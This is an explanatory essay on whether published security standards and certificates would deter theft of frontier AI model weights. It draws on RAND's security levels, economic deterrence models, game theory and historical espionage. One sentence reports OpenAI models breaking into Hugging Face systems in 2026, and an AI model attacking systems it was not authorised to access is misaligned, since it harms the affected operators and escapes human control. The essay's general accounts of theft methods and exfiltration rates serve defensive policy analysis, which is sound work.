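# Security certification and the deterrence of AI model-weight theft

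## Model weights, their theft and the rules proposed to prevent it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend months and a great deal of money producing these weights, which are their main asset. The weights are stored in a file that can be copied at almost no cost, and anyone who has a copy and enough of the right chips can run the model.

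Some security specialists and former officials want governments to push labs towards stronger protection, or to require it. Governments could, for example, require a lab to meet a published security standard before it may train, hold or release its strongest models. Such a rule would probably make theft harder, but nobody appears to have measured directly whether it would also lead thieves to give up trying.

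### What a thief gets, and what else a thief needs

Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, described weights as massive matrices, or very large tables of numbers, that are usually stored in data centres. Some copies at that time were still on researchers' own machines. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model's outputs fit its training data. Running the finished model, called inference, means passing an input through those tables to get an output.

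In a study of how to secure model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The developers also had to gather training data and work out algorithmic improvements. A competitor would need all of this to reproduce the weights honestly, but a thief needs only the file, which for GPT-4 was probably terabytes in size and would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

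RAND listed only two things that a thief needs besides the file. One is the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power for inference, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text. That price understates the thief's cost a little, because it assumes hardware that is already installed and busy. A model of several terabytes does not fit in the memory of one chip, so the thief needs a cluster of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and engineers to make the system work. One cluster could be enough for a small team with a few questions for the model, but a government that wanted its ministries to use the model daily would need a great many.

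A lab also loses control over how people use its model once someone else has the weights. When customers use a model over the internet, it can refuse their requests, and the lab can monitor their use and close their accounts. Thiergart pointed out that anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training. The lab also can't recall a stolen copy. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary's theft of weights could erase a national technological lead of what may be years.

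A lab's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, can be worth stealing as well as its weights. Thiergart noted that these insights may amount to a couple of lines of code, which an engineer can memorise and take out of the lab. Terabytes of weights can't be memorised, and a transfer of that size is easier for a lab to notice, which is partly why RAND treated weights as easier to protect.

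### Who the thieves are

The subject here is theft by people. AI models can also break into computer systems. OpenAI's models did so in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as *AISN #78* recounts (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping a model from escaping or attacking others is a problem of containment, which has its own literature.

Criminals want money, which they can try to get by ransoming or selling the weights. Rival firms want a shortcut to a product, though a firm that builds on stolen weights has to hide where they came from. States may want a model for their armed forces, intelligence services or industries. Insiders, who already have access to the lab, may act out of a grudge, for pay, or on behalf of any of the others. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an outside organisation gets its own recruit hired.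 The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. An insider could take weights the same way if a lab let its staff copy them freely.

RAND counted 38 methods of stealing model weights, in nine categories, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. Some need only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The list also includes distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. Because distillation needs no access to the weights, it is better described as an alternative to stealing them.

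### The public record

RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable in the world, and thought a second case might also count. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. "Leak" is broader than "theft" because it includes a copy that somebody received legitimately and then passed on. This difference probably explains why the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

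Two incidents in 2026 came close to weight theft. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that in May a hacking group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to publish them if no buyer came forward. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected, and the OECD's summary does not mention weights.

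The other victim was the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which confirmed in June that intruders had copied non-public data, including data on people in its clinical trials. An extortion group, FulcrumSec, demanded $25 million and said that most of what it took was AI models and related material. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* describes three models that the group released as samples and quotes its admission that nearly everything the models could do was "over our heads". A later release supposedly contained 30 models. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports the group's claims that Chinese buyers had shown interest and that it had got in through login credentials exposed in the code of two company websites. According to Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*, Novo Nordisk has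 neither confirmed nor denied the claims about AI models.

If FulcrumSec is telling the truth, people have now stolen model weights, and by a fairly crude method. But these were specialised models for drug research, and Novo Nordisk is not a frontier lab. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no confirmed theft of weights from a frontier lab, though court files may hold cases that the press missed.

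Relying heavily on this would be a mistake, because state-backed intruders typically go undetected for years, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a lab guards its weights uses a scale from the same RAND study. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level is defined by the attacker it should stop.

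| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some of what the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
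| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2. SL2 includes no measures against insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, though from SL2 upwards this mostly means stopping most attempts, not all. An SL5 system is only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them, and RAND judged that no lab could reach SL5 in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain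 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, an assessment Anthropic disputes, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

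### Standards, certificates and requirements

A security level describes how much protection a lab has, but it does not require labs to have that protection or provide for inspections. RAND states that its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

An invented lab, Calder AI, may help to distinguish the terms. Suppose a standards body publishes a document that calls for labs to keep weights on servers with no internet connection, give no more than thirty people access to them, and pass a yearly test in which a hired team tries to steal them. This document is a standard, which Calder can follow fully, partly or not at all.

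Calder decides to follow the standard and invites an outside assessor, who spends six weeks at the lab and signs a certificate stating that Calder meets it. The certificate records what that assessor found at Calder during those six weeks. The government then passes a law that forbids any lab to run a model above a certain capability without a certificate. Calder now faces a legal requirement for the first time, as does its careless competitor, which has never been assessed.

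A government could adopt either the requirement or the certificate alone. It could require labs to meet the standard but accept their word that they had, and fine any lab whose claim proved false. Thieves would then know what the law required but not whether Calder had complied. Or the certificate could stay voluntary, in which case the labs with the weakest security would have the least reason to apply.

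Calder's standard also mixes two kinds of requirement. The isolated servers and the limit of thirty people are measures, which an assessor can check by looking, while the failed burglary is an outcome. RAND's scale has the same split. It defines each level by an outcome (a particular kind of attacker probably fails) and then lists measures that experts think would achieve it. Some of those measures are existing government standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, and SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's scheme for cloud services. A rule for AI labs could therefore build on existing standards, although neither of these was written specifically for model weights.

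Proposals differ in how much pressure they would put on labs. Many labs already publish voluntary policies that tie stronger models to stronger safeguards, but a lab can rewrite its own policy. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group that wants US labs to be able to reach SL5, suggested rewarding labs that reach a given security level, perhaps with cheaper power or an exemption from building regulations. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and should be required to.

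### Thieves who fail and thieves who never try

During the Cold War, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial makes success so unlikely or expensive that the attempt no longer looks worthwhile. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as prison, sanctions or retaliation, without changing the chance of success. Calder's isolated servers work by denial, while an extradition treaty works by punishment, at least against thieves who might travel. Access logs do some of both, because thieves must either spend effort avoiding them or leave evidence for investigators.

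Security can reduce theft without deterring anyone, because more attempts fail. But the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. RAND attached this warning to its estimates of how feasible each method of attack is, which apply to a single operation. Suppose each operation against Calder has a 5 per cent chance of success, and thieves make twenty independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If Calder improves its defences until each attempt has a 1 per cent chance, that figure falls to about 18 per cent. If the defences stay the same but thieves make only two attempts, it falls to just under 10 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may teach the thief where the defences are or alert the lab.

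An isolated server stops thieves even if they have never heard of it, but it deters them only if they believe it exists and account for it when deciding whether to try. Secret security can therefore make thefts fail but can do little to deter them, which is the reason for wanting public standards and certificates that outsiders trust.

The existing record does not help to show whether thieves stayed away or tried and failed. Either could explain the absence of confirmed thefts from frontier labs, as could a successful theft that a state kept quiet about.

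## The case that known, reliable security rules would deter theft

No one can tell from the public record whether security deters thieves, so the case for deterrence starts from how a thief would decide. Stealing model weights takes people and money that a criminal group, rival firm or intelligence agency could use for something else. If a security rule makes the theft a bad investment, and the thief knows this, the thief should drop the plan.

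### When a theft is worth trying

The economist Gary Becker assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. He added that the approach does not require offenders to have perfect knowledge or to calculate very quickly.

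Becker was mainly interested in police and courts, so in his formulas p is the probability of conviction and the offender's proceeds are certain. With model weights the bigger doubt is whether the theft will work at all. Here p therefore stands for the success probability, the chance that one operation succeeds, as the thief estimates it. R is the net reward, or what the weights are worth to the thief beyond the best alternative way of getting similar capability. The operation costs c. F is the expected penalty: the chance that somebody identifies the thief, multiplied by the cost that would follow. The thief pays c and risks F whether or not the operation succeeds, so it is worth trying only if

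pR > c + F

Dividing both sides by R gives the break-even success probability, (c + F)/R. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) uses almost the same condition for terrorists. In its model, they attack only if a target's value times the chance of success exceeds an opportunity cost, which can include retaliation, lost foreign aid and the lost chance to attack somebody else.

Suppose an operation against Calder AI, the invented lab, costs $50 million. The thief sees a 10 per cent chance that investigators will identify it, which would cost it $200 million in sanctions and lost business, so F is $20 million. The thief puts its chance of success at 30 per cent. Then a security rule comes in and cuts that chance to 5 per cent. Three thieves who value the weights differently would do these sums:

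| Net reward (R) | Expected result at 30% | Expected result at 5% | What the rule changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 million | −$25 million | −$62.5 million | Nothing: this thief never tried |
| $800 million | +$170 million | −$30 million | The thief gives up |
| $2 billion | +$530 million | +$30 million | Nothing: the thief still tries |

The rule changes the decision only if R is between about $233 million ($70 million ÷ 0.30) and $1.4 billion ($70 million ÷ 0.05). For some criminals, R may already be below that range. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model. At $100 million, a thief who meant to sell would need a 70 per cent chance of success to break even. For a government that expects a military advantage, R may be above the range, in which case the rule would not deter it.

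The upper limit rises much further if the rule also makes each operation more expensive. If c rises to $200 million, the limit becomes $220 million ÷ 0.05, or $4.4 billion. At a 5 per cent success rate, a thief pays for twenty operations, on average, for each success, so every extra million in cost or expected penalty raises the limit by $20 million, compared with about $3.3 million at a 30 per cent success rate. A measure that raises a thief's costs, such as one that forces them to recruit an insider, therefore adds more deterrence at a lab that is already hard to rob.

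The penalty is harder to raise, because investigators have to identify the thief. Banerjee suggests that a lab could train its model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, then try that phrase on any service it suspected of running a stolen copy. This might catch a thief who sold access to the model, but would do little against an intelligence agency that kept it on its own computers.

The sums also assume that thieves care only about the average result. Becker reported estimates for seven types of US felony, and offenders mostly responded more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, that pattern means that they like risk. The limits are therefore approximate. A thief who likes risk would keep trying at rewards somewhat below $1.4 billion, while an official who expects blame for an expensive failure might give up at rewards well above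 it.

### Protection that goes only part of the way

Thieves can also choose how hard to try. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who decides how many attempts to make after seeing how well the defender has protected the system. The attacker makes no attempts once the chance that an attempt will succeed falls to roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the gain, which is Becker's threshold without the penalty. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

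Before that point, better security can make the attacker try harder. In one of their illustrations, the gain is ten times the cost of an attempt. If each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of success, the attacker's best plan is to make about two attempts. If the defender cuts that chance to 24 per cent, the best plan is nearly four, because the prize is still worth pursuing but takes more work to get. Below about 9.5 per cent, the best plan is to make none. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls throughout, from about 93 per cent to 63 per cent and then to zero.

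A modest security rule could therefore lead to more attempted thefts but fewer successful ones. A regulator who counted only attempts would conclude that the rule had backfired. In this model, most of the deterrence of any one thief comes from the last increases in security, rather than building steadily with each one.

### Hardening and publicity

In the example, 5 per cent was both the real chance of success and the thief's estimate of it, but a rule can change one without changing the other. Adding defences (hardening) changes the real chance, while news about the defences (publicity) changes the thief's estimate. The decision to try depends only on the estimate, but the outcome of the attempt depends on the real chance.

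The table below shows the chance that each thief ends up with the weights after one decision, for the two thieves who were willing to rob Calder before the rule.

| Real chance of success | Thief's estimate | Thief with R = $800 million | Thief with R = $2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | Tries: 30% | Tries: 30% |
| 5% (hardening only) | 30% | Tries: 5% | Tries: 5% |
| 30% (publicity only) | 5% | Stays away: 0% | Tries: 30% |
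| 5% (both) | 5% | Stays away: 0% | Tries: 5% |

If Calder improves its defences in secret, a thief who would gain $800 million from success still expects a $170 million profit and makes the attempt, although the operation now loses $30 million on average. Calder is much safer, but it still has to deal with an intruder, who will succeed one time in twenty.

If Calder relies on publicity alone, it is bluffing. The $800 million thief stays away, although it would have had a 30 per cent chance of success, but the $2 billion thief still tries and faces the old defences. One successful theft could also expose the bluff to everyone.

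Once a lab has hardened its systems, publicity removes only the remaining 5 per cent risk per attempt, but that risk builds up if thieves keep trying. Publicity is therefore most useful where many thieves are interested and most of them would gain rewards in the middle range. It can also do harm, because an honest account of a lab's defences might encourage a thief who had overestimated them.

There is some experimental evidence that merely believing a target is defended can deter attackers. University at Buffalo's *The dangers of disclosing defensive strategies* (2025) describes a study by Kyle Hunt and three colleagues in which nearly 1,000 participants played pirates trying to steal treasure from two beaches. A queen announced which beaches she had defended, but participants knew she might be lying. They stated what they believed, then chose to attack one beach or neither. Participants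 who believed both beaches were defended were more likely to attack neither, even when the belief was false. Otherwise, they tended to attack the beach they thought was unprotected.

The study supports the idea that attackers act on their estimates, but it cannot show how easily a lab or a government could change a professional thief's estimate. The participants were playing for experimental rewards, and those playing pirates had only the queen's word to rely on, whereas an intelligence agency can spend months checking a lab's claims about itself.

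### Precautions that a thief can see

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, showed why it matters whether thieves can see a defence before they choose a target. His model has many identical households and no police. Iron bars on a window are visible from the street, so they may send a burglar to another house, which Shavell called the diversion effect. They also reduce what a burglar who does break in can take. A safe can't be seen from outside, so it protects its owner only by reducing what the burglar can take. Households in the model therefore spend less on protection when burglars can't see it.

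Hidden safes can still deter burglars if enough people have them. Burglars learn from experience that houses tend to have safes, and they burgle less because it pays less everywhere. A household deciding alone ignores this benefit, because one more safe hardly changes what burglars expect on average.

The same thing can happen with labs. Suppose a hidden security measure costs each lab $10 million a year and saves it $6 million by making thefts fail. If every lab adopts the measure, each saves another $8 million because fewer thieves try. A lab deciding alone would turn the measure down, but a rule requiring every lab to adopt it would leave each one $4 million better off.

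Shavell's assumption of a large number of households does not fit frontier AI very well. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so one lab's security affects what thieves expect from the whole group, and a lab should take more of the deterrent benefit into account than a household does. However, weight thieves have far less experience to learn from than burglars, who learn about safes from thousands of burglaries. Hidden measures might therefore take years to affect weight thieves' estimates, which is a reason to announce the measures.

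Shavell also discussed how to make a hidden precaution visible, using the example of a car window sticker that names the alarm inside. The sticker works only if thieves know that drivers without the alarm cannot get one, because a sticker that anyone can buy soon means nothing. A security certificate would likewise work only if thieves knew that AI developers without the certified security could not get one.

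### Why a lab might gain by binding itself

A thief planning an operation months ahead also has to guess what the defences will be when it happens. Game theorists study this kind of problem with Stackelberg games, in which one side, the leader, commits to a course of action and the other side sees the commitment before it moves. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small abstract game in which the leader gains from committing. The numbers in the game happen to fit a lab that is deciding whether to pay for a team to trace stolen weights to the thief. The team can't get the weights back, so it helps the lab only if it deters thieves.

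| | Thief strikes | Thief stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tracing team | Lab 1, thief 1 | Lab 3, thief 0 |
| Tracing team | Lab 0, thief 0 | Lab 2, thief 1 |

The rows show that the thief does better by striking if the lab has no team and by staying away if it has one. The columns show that the lab saves a point by having no team, whatever the thief does. A lab that is free to choose will therefore go without one. The thief foresees this and strikes, and the lab gets 1. If the lab is bound to keep the team, the thief stays away and the lab gets 2.

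Conitzer points out that an announcement isn't enough, because the leader would still gain by going back on it and the other player knows that. A law with inspections could hold the lab to its word. A lab might even welcome such a law for that reason, although it pays for the team.

The lab can do even better by committing to have the team on duty 51 per cent of the time, on days chosen at random. The thief knows the percentage but not the days, and still does slightly better by staying away. The lab's average result rises to 2.49. But committing to a predictable action can be disastrous, as it would be for a rock-paper-scissors player who promised to play rock. Under a security rule, the public should therefore know how often and how hard inspectors test a lab, but not when they will come. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) extends the theory to cases like this,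 where the power to commit depends on how much the other side can observe.

Security agencies have used these ideas. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes one program that randomises police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and another that assigns US air marshals to flights. It also shows that, in a large class of games where the attacker picks one target, the best schedule to commit to when attackers are watching is also a sound choice when they aren't, so the defender doesn't need to know which is true. That result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an intelligence agency interested in several labs could.

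Bier likewise found that a defender would rather make its allocation of resources public than keep it secret. Her model assumes that attackers observe spending on defence perfectly, and it leaves out hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge.

Secrecy can work better than disclosure in other models. In *Modeling secrecy and deception*, which follows a defender and an attacker over several periods, the defender can sometimes get more security for its money by hiding or misrepresenting its defences. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) found in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* that revealing its defences first can hurt a government that misjudges what its enemies want. The government may overspend on the most valuable targets or leave less valuable ones undefended. An AI security rule could have the second problem if it protected only a lab's largest model and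 thieves were content with a smaller one.

Most of these models concern a defender who must spread limited resources over many places, so publishing the plan also reveals the gaps. A rule that set the same minimum for every frontier lab would reveal less. Thieves could still learn from it which defences to prepare for, so the details of each lab's systems are probably better kept secret.

### Making theft cost more than training

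In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes the more practical goal of making weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. His "security doomers" are people who think that labs can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage concedes that attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and that states may spend heavily. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Like RAND, he thinks that weights are easier to protect than algorithmic insights.

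This target can be expressed in the decision model. If a thief could build an equivalent model for $1 billion, stealing one saves it at most that much, so R can't be higher than $1 billion. The average cost of a successful theft is (c + F)/p. With the figures used for Calder, the rule raises that cost from about $233 million, less than a quarter of the cost of training, to about $1.4 billion, 40 per cent more than training.

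Comparing the cost of stealing a model with the cost of training one makes sense only for thieves who could do either. A government without enough chips or engineers can't recreate a frontier model just by spending money, and one that can may not want to wait. Brundage also expects training runs to become more expensive than Stuxnet was, if they haven't already. Once a model costs $5 billion to train, stealing it for $1 billion would save $4 billion. To deter theft of the next generation of models, security might have to be several times more expensive to defeat than it was for the last.

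Brundage is confident mainly because the weights are so large and so few people need to handle them. Almost all uses of a model, including most research, require only its answers. A lab could therefore keep the weights inside a data centre whose connections let through only certain kinds of data, in limited amounts. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights. Guards would protect the building, and well-funded teams would repeatedly test the defences by trying to break in.

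Brundage offers two comparisons to show that security on this scale is possible, one of them with nuclear weapons. Many people would like to steal one, yet no terrorist has destroyed New York or San Francisco. He credits the billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years spent on security, which have made building a bomb cheaper, or at least less deadly, than stealing one. He responds to the objection that these weapons sit unused while AI models run all day by saying that the weapons also have to be available whenever they are needed.

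The warhead comparison is fair evidence that governments can guard something valuable for decades, but it is a weaker guide to deterring weight theft. A warhead is a physical object, so its owner will notice if it is stolen. Anyone who takes one risks death, and that penalty accounts for much of the deterrence, whereas a thief who copies weights may never be identified. The design of the first atomic bomb would be a closer parallel because it was information, and Soviet spies copied it from the Manhattan Project despite the project's wartime security.

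Brundage also compares model weights to root cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that certificate authorities use to vouch, directly or through intermediaries, for the identity of websites. A stolen root key could be worth billions of dollars to a criminal, yet companies routinely keep such keys safe while billions of people rely on them. This is the better of the two comparisons, because a key is information that anyone could copy and people can benefit from it without having it.

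Unlike a root key, which is tiny and can be kept offline except on rare occasions, model weights have to sit on many chips that serve customers all day. If a root key leaks, browser makers can stop trusting it, but nobody can cancel a stolen model. The main point in favour of weights is their size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists this as an advantage for the defender, along with the largely predictable traffic of a model. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an extremely large number of calls to the model every day.

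If a thief has taken over a server and can disguise a tenth of its outgoing traffic as ordinary answers, stealing a two-terabyte model would take roughly 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, when the data centre sends out ten gigabytes of text a day, but only 20 days when it sends out a terabyte a day. A limit on outgoing data is therefore strong protection for a model used by a few hundred researchers, but for a popular product the lab also needs some way to check that the answers are real.

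### Why a lab might not do enough by itself

Labs pay for some security without any rule, but they may pay for too little even if more would deter thieves, because a lab bears the whole cost of its security and only part of the harm from a theft. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality.

The main drawback of tighter security is that it slows research. If fewer employees can use the weights, some can contribute less to the research, and if teams keep secrets from each other, fewer people look at each problem. Brundage writes that a company could not accept a measure that slowed its work by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. A rule helps because it also slows rival labs, at least those in the same country.

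Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the lab's shareholders. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could redistribute a model at scale without its safeguards, and that theft by a rival power could intensify the race to build more capable AI. Brundage adds that the public may never find out about a hack, in which case the company keeps its reputation while users and national security suffer.

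A standard model of security spending by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb illustrates the size of the gap. Under fairly broad assumptions, as Ebel and Mitra restate the result, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss from a breach. Suppose a theft would cost Calder $1 billion and everybody else $4 billion, and that without new security the chance of one is 30 per cent a year. Calder's expected loss is $300 million a year, so it should spend at most about $110 million a year. If everybody's losses are counted, the limit is about $550 million. A programme costing $300 million a year could therefore be well worth having overall but a bad investment for Calder.

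Gordon and Loeb's model has no attacker who reacts to the defender. When Ebel and Mitra added one, the defender's best spending was generally well above the original figure, because driving the attacker off completely might now be worth the cost. Full deterrence is not always worth it, however. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied attackers who search for ways to exploit AI systems, which is a different problem from weight theft but involves a similar choice. Their attacker gives up once the defender is quick enough at finding weaknesses and repairing the damage. With repair speed held fixed, the defender pays for full deterrence only if the price of finding weaknesses faster is below a limit proportional to its own loss. At higher prices, the defender either buys some protection and accepts that attacks will continue, or buys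 none.

If a theft costs society five times what it costs the lab, society's limit is five times as high. Some defences that fall between the two limits would deter thieves and be worth their price to society, but a lab has no reason to buy them in full. Labs also lack one advantage of Majumdar and Chavan's defender, who can shorten an exploit's usefulness to the attacker by repairing the flaw quickly. A stolen model remains useful until it is out of date.

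Simon Field, a researcher at the British Home Office, made this argument about cars. He estimated that car theft cost the United States $6 billion in 1985, or about $45 per car per year, and calculated that it would be worth spending a few hundred dollars per car on built-in security. Owners had little reason to pay for this, because most of the cost of theft reached them through insurance premiums and government spending, however careful they were. Field concluded that governments should set security standards for all cars.

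Externalities can also lead to too much security. In Bier's model, when each target has its own defender, protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely. The other defenders then spend more, and the resulting race costs them more in total than it saves. She notes that the opposite happens with computer viruses, where one user's protection helps everybody and others are tempted to rely on it.

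Which of these describes AI labs depends largely on what thieves can see. A lab gains by being harder to rob than a competitor only if thieves can tell the two apart, and at present they often can't from public statements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. This looks more like Shavell's hidden safes than his iron bars, so labs probably spend too little on security. Published certificates would make it easier for thieves to compare labs. That would give labs a new reason to improve their security, though part of that reason would be to send thieves to a competitor. A common minimum weakens this motive among the labs it covers.

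Governments could also help close the gap with subsidies and other support. Shavell suggested subsidies for cases where people take too few precautions, though he noted that a government can subsidize purchases more easily than habits such as locking the door. Brundage wants public money for research, tax credits for chip companies that develop better protection, and free designs for secure systems that every lab could copy. These measures would make security cheaper and a legal requirement easier to meet. But a lab that has taken a subsidy can still relax its defences when a deadline approaches, and a patient thief will know to wait for that.

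## The case that capable states would try anyway

People who doubt that security rules would deter governments think a capable state would behave like one of the thieves in the Calder AI calculations. That thief kept trying after the new rule cut its chance of success to 5 per cent, because the $2 billion it expected to gain from a successful theft was still more than the average cost of achieving one. They think a capable state would also be richer and harder to punish. If they are right, a rule would make more state operations fail, but states would keep attempting them.

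### What a state could gain and what it could spend

American labs often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China. In a forum post, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) replies that a state's hackers could easily steal the labs' secrets. On this account, if they stole a model that could do AI research better than people, the rival government would gain that capability and the United States would lose its lead just when it needed the time for safety work.

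On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. US authorities added that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to the Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026). Even so, an intelligence agency that collects other countries' encrypted messages would value a model that can find weaknesses in encryption, whatever its market price.

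States can also pay for much larger operations than criminals can. RAND defined its attackers partly by the resources behind a single operation. A standard operation by a leading state agency, the kind that SL4 is meant to stop, can draw on about 100 specialists for a year and a budget of up to $10 million. A top-priority operation, the kind that SL5 is meant to stop, can have 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and access to communications networks that the state has built up over decades.

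If a government values Calder's weights at $20 billion more than its best alternative, and we ignore penalties, dividing the cost of an operation by that reward gives the break-even chance of success. A $10 million operation is worth trying if its chance of success is above one in 2,000, and a $1 billion operation if its chance is above one in 20. Calder could not prove by testing that its defences were good enough to make the cheaper operation not worth trying. A hired team would have to fail about 6,000 independent attempts in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below one in 2,000.

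The $20 billion is an invented figure, and a government may never work out a real one. It may just believe that leadership in AI will decide who is militarily strongest. Intelligence agencies also pay their permanent staff whether or not a particular operation goes ahead, so one more target may cost them little.

But their best people and tools are scarce. A team that spends three years on Calder can't spend those years on a rival's submarines, and losing that other work is probably the biggest drawback of a top-priority operation. This scarcity is also why even the richest states can run only a few such operations at a time.

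### Earlier thefts from guarded programmes

States have often tried to steal secrets they knew were well guarded. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme. Former officials told the newspaper that the attack seemed to come from China, which denied any part in it. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it knew of no breach of classified information. The intruders had encrypted the data on its way out, so investigators couldn't tell exactly what they had taken.

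Several terabytes is about the size of a frontier model, so the case is a warning against relying on size alone to prevent theft. It also offers some support for isolation because, according to the same newspaper report, the flight control and sensor systems had no connection to the internet and the intruders did not reach them.

The later case of Su Bin gives a rough idea of what such a theft costs. Su, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two hackers in China to steal data from US defence contractors, including files on the C-17 transport plane. In a report that the FBI quoted in its complaint, the hackers put the cost of the C-17 operation at 2.7 million yuan, or roughly $400,000, and the cost of developing the plane at $3.4 billion. They had reason to exaggerate, but even if the operation cost a hundred times as much, that would be little more than 1 per cent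 of the development cost. Stolen weights are also easier to use than stolen aircraft plans, because the thief can run them on chips already in use instead of having to build a factory.

The atomic bomb is an older example, with stronger security. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, was a fenced and guarded site where censors read the mail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed British security checks, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed only the following January. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, had independently passed on information about the same bomb, and the United States never charged him.

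These cases show that strong, well-known security does not always deter a state that badly wants something. But they can't show how often such security does deter states, because successful thefts eventually come to light, while plans that an agency considered and dropped usually don't.

### Penalties that reach the wrong people

Su was sentenced to 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine, and Fuchs served nine years. Neither sentence did much harm to the governments that received the secrets. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

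Companies have more to lose, because they own assets abroad and want to sell there. In 2018 a US court convicted Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer, of stealing control software from its American supplier, AMSC, with the help of an AMSC employee. AMSC had lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs. Sinovel had to pay a $1.5 million fine and $57.5 million in compensation.

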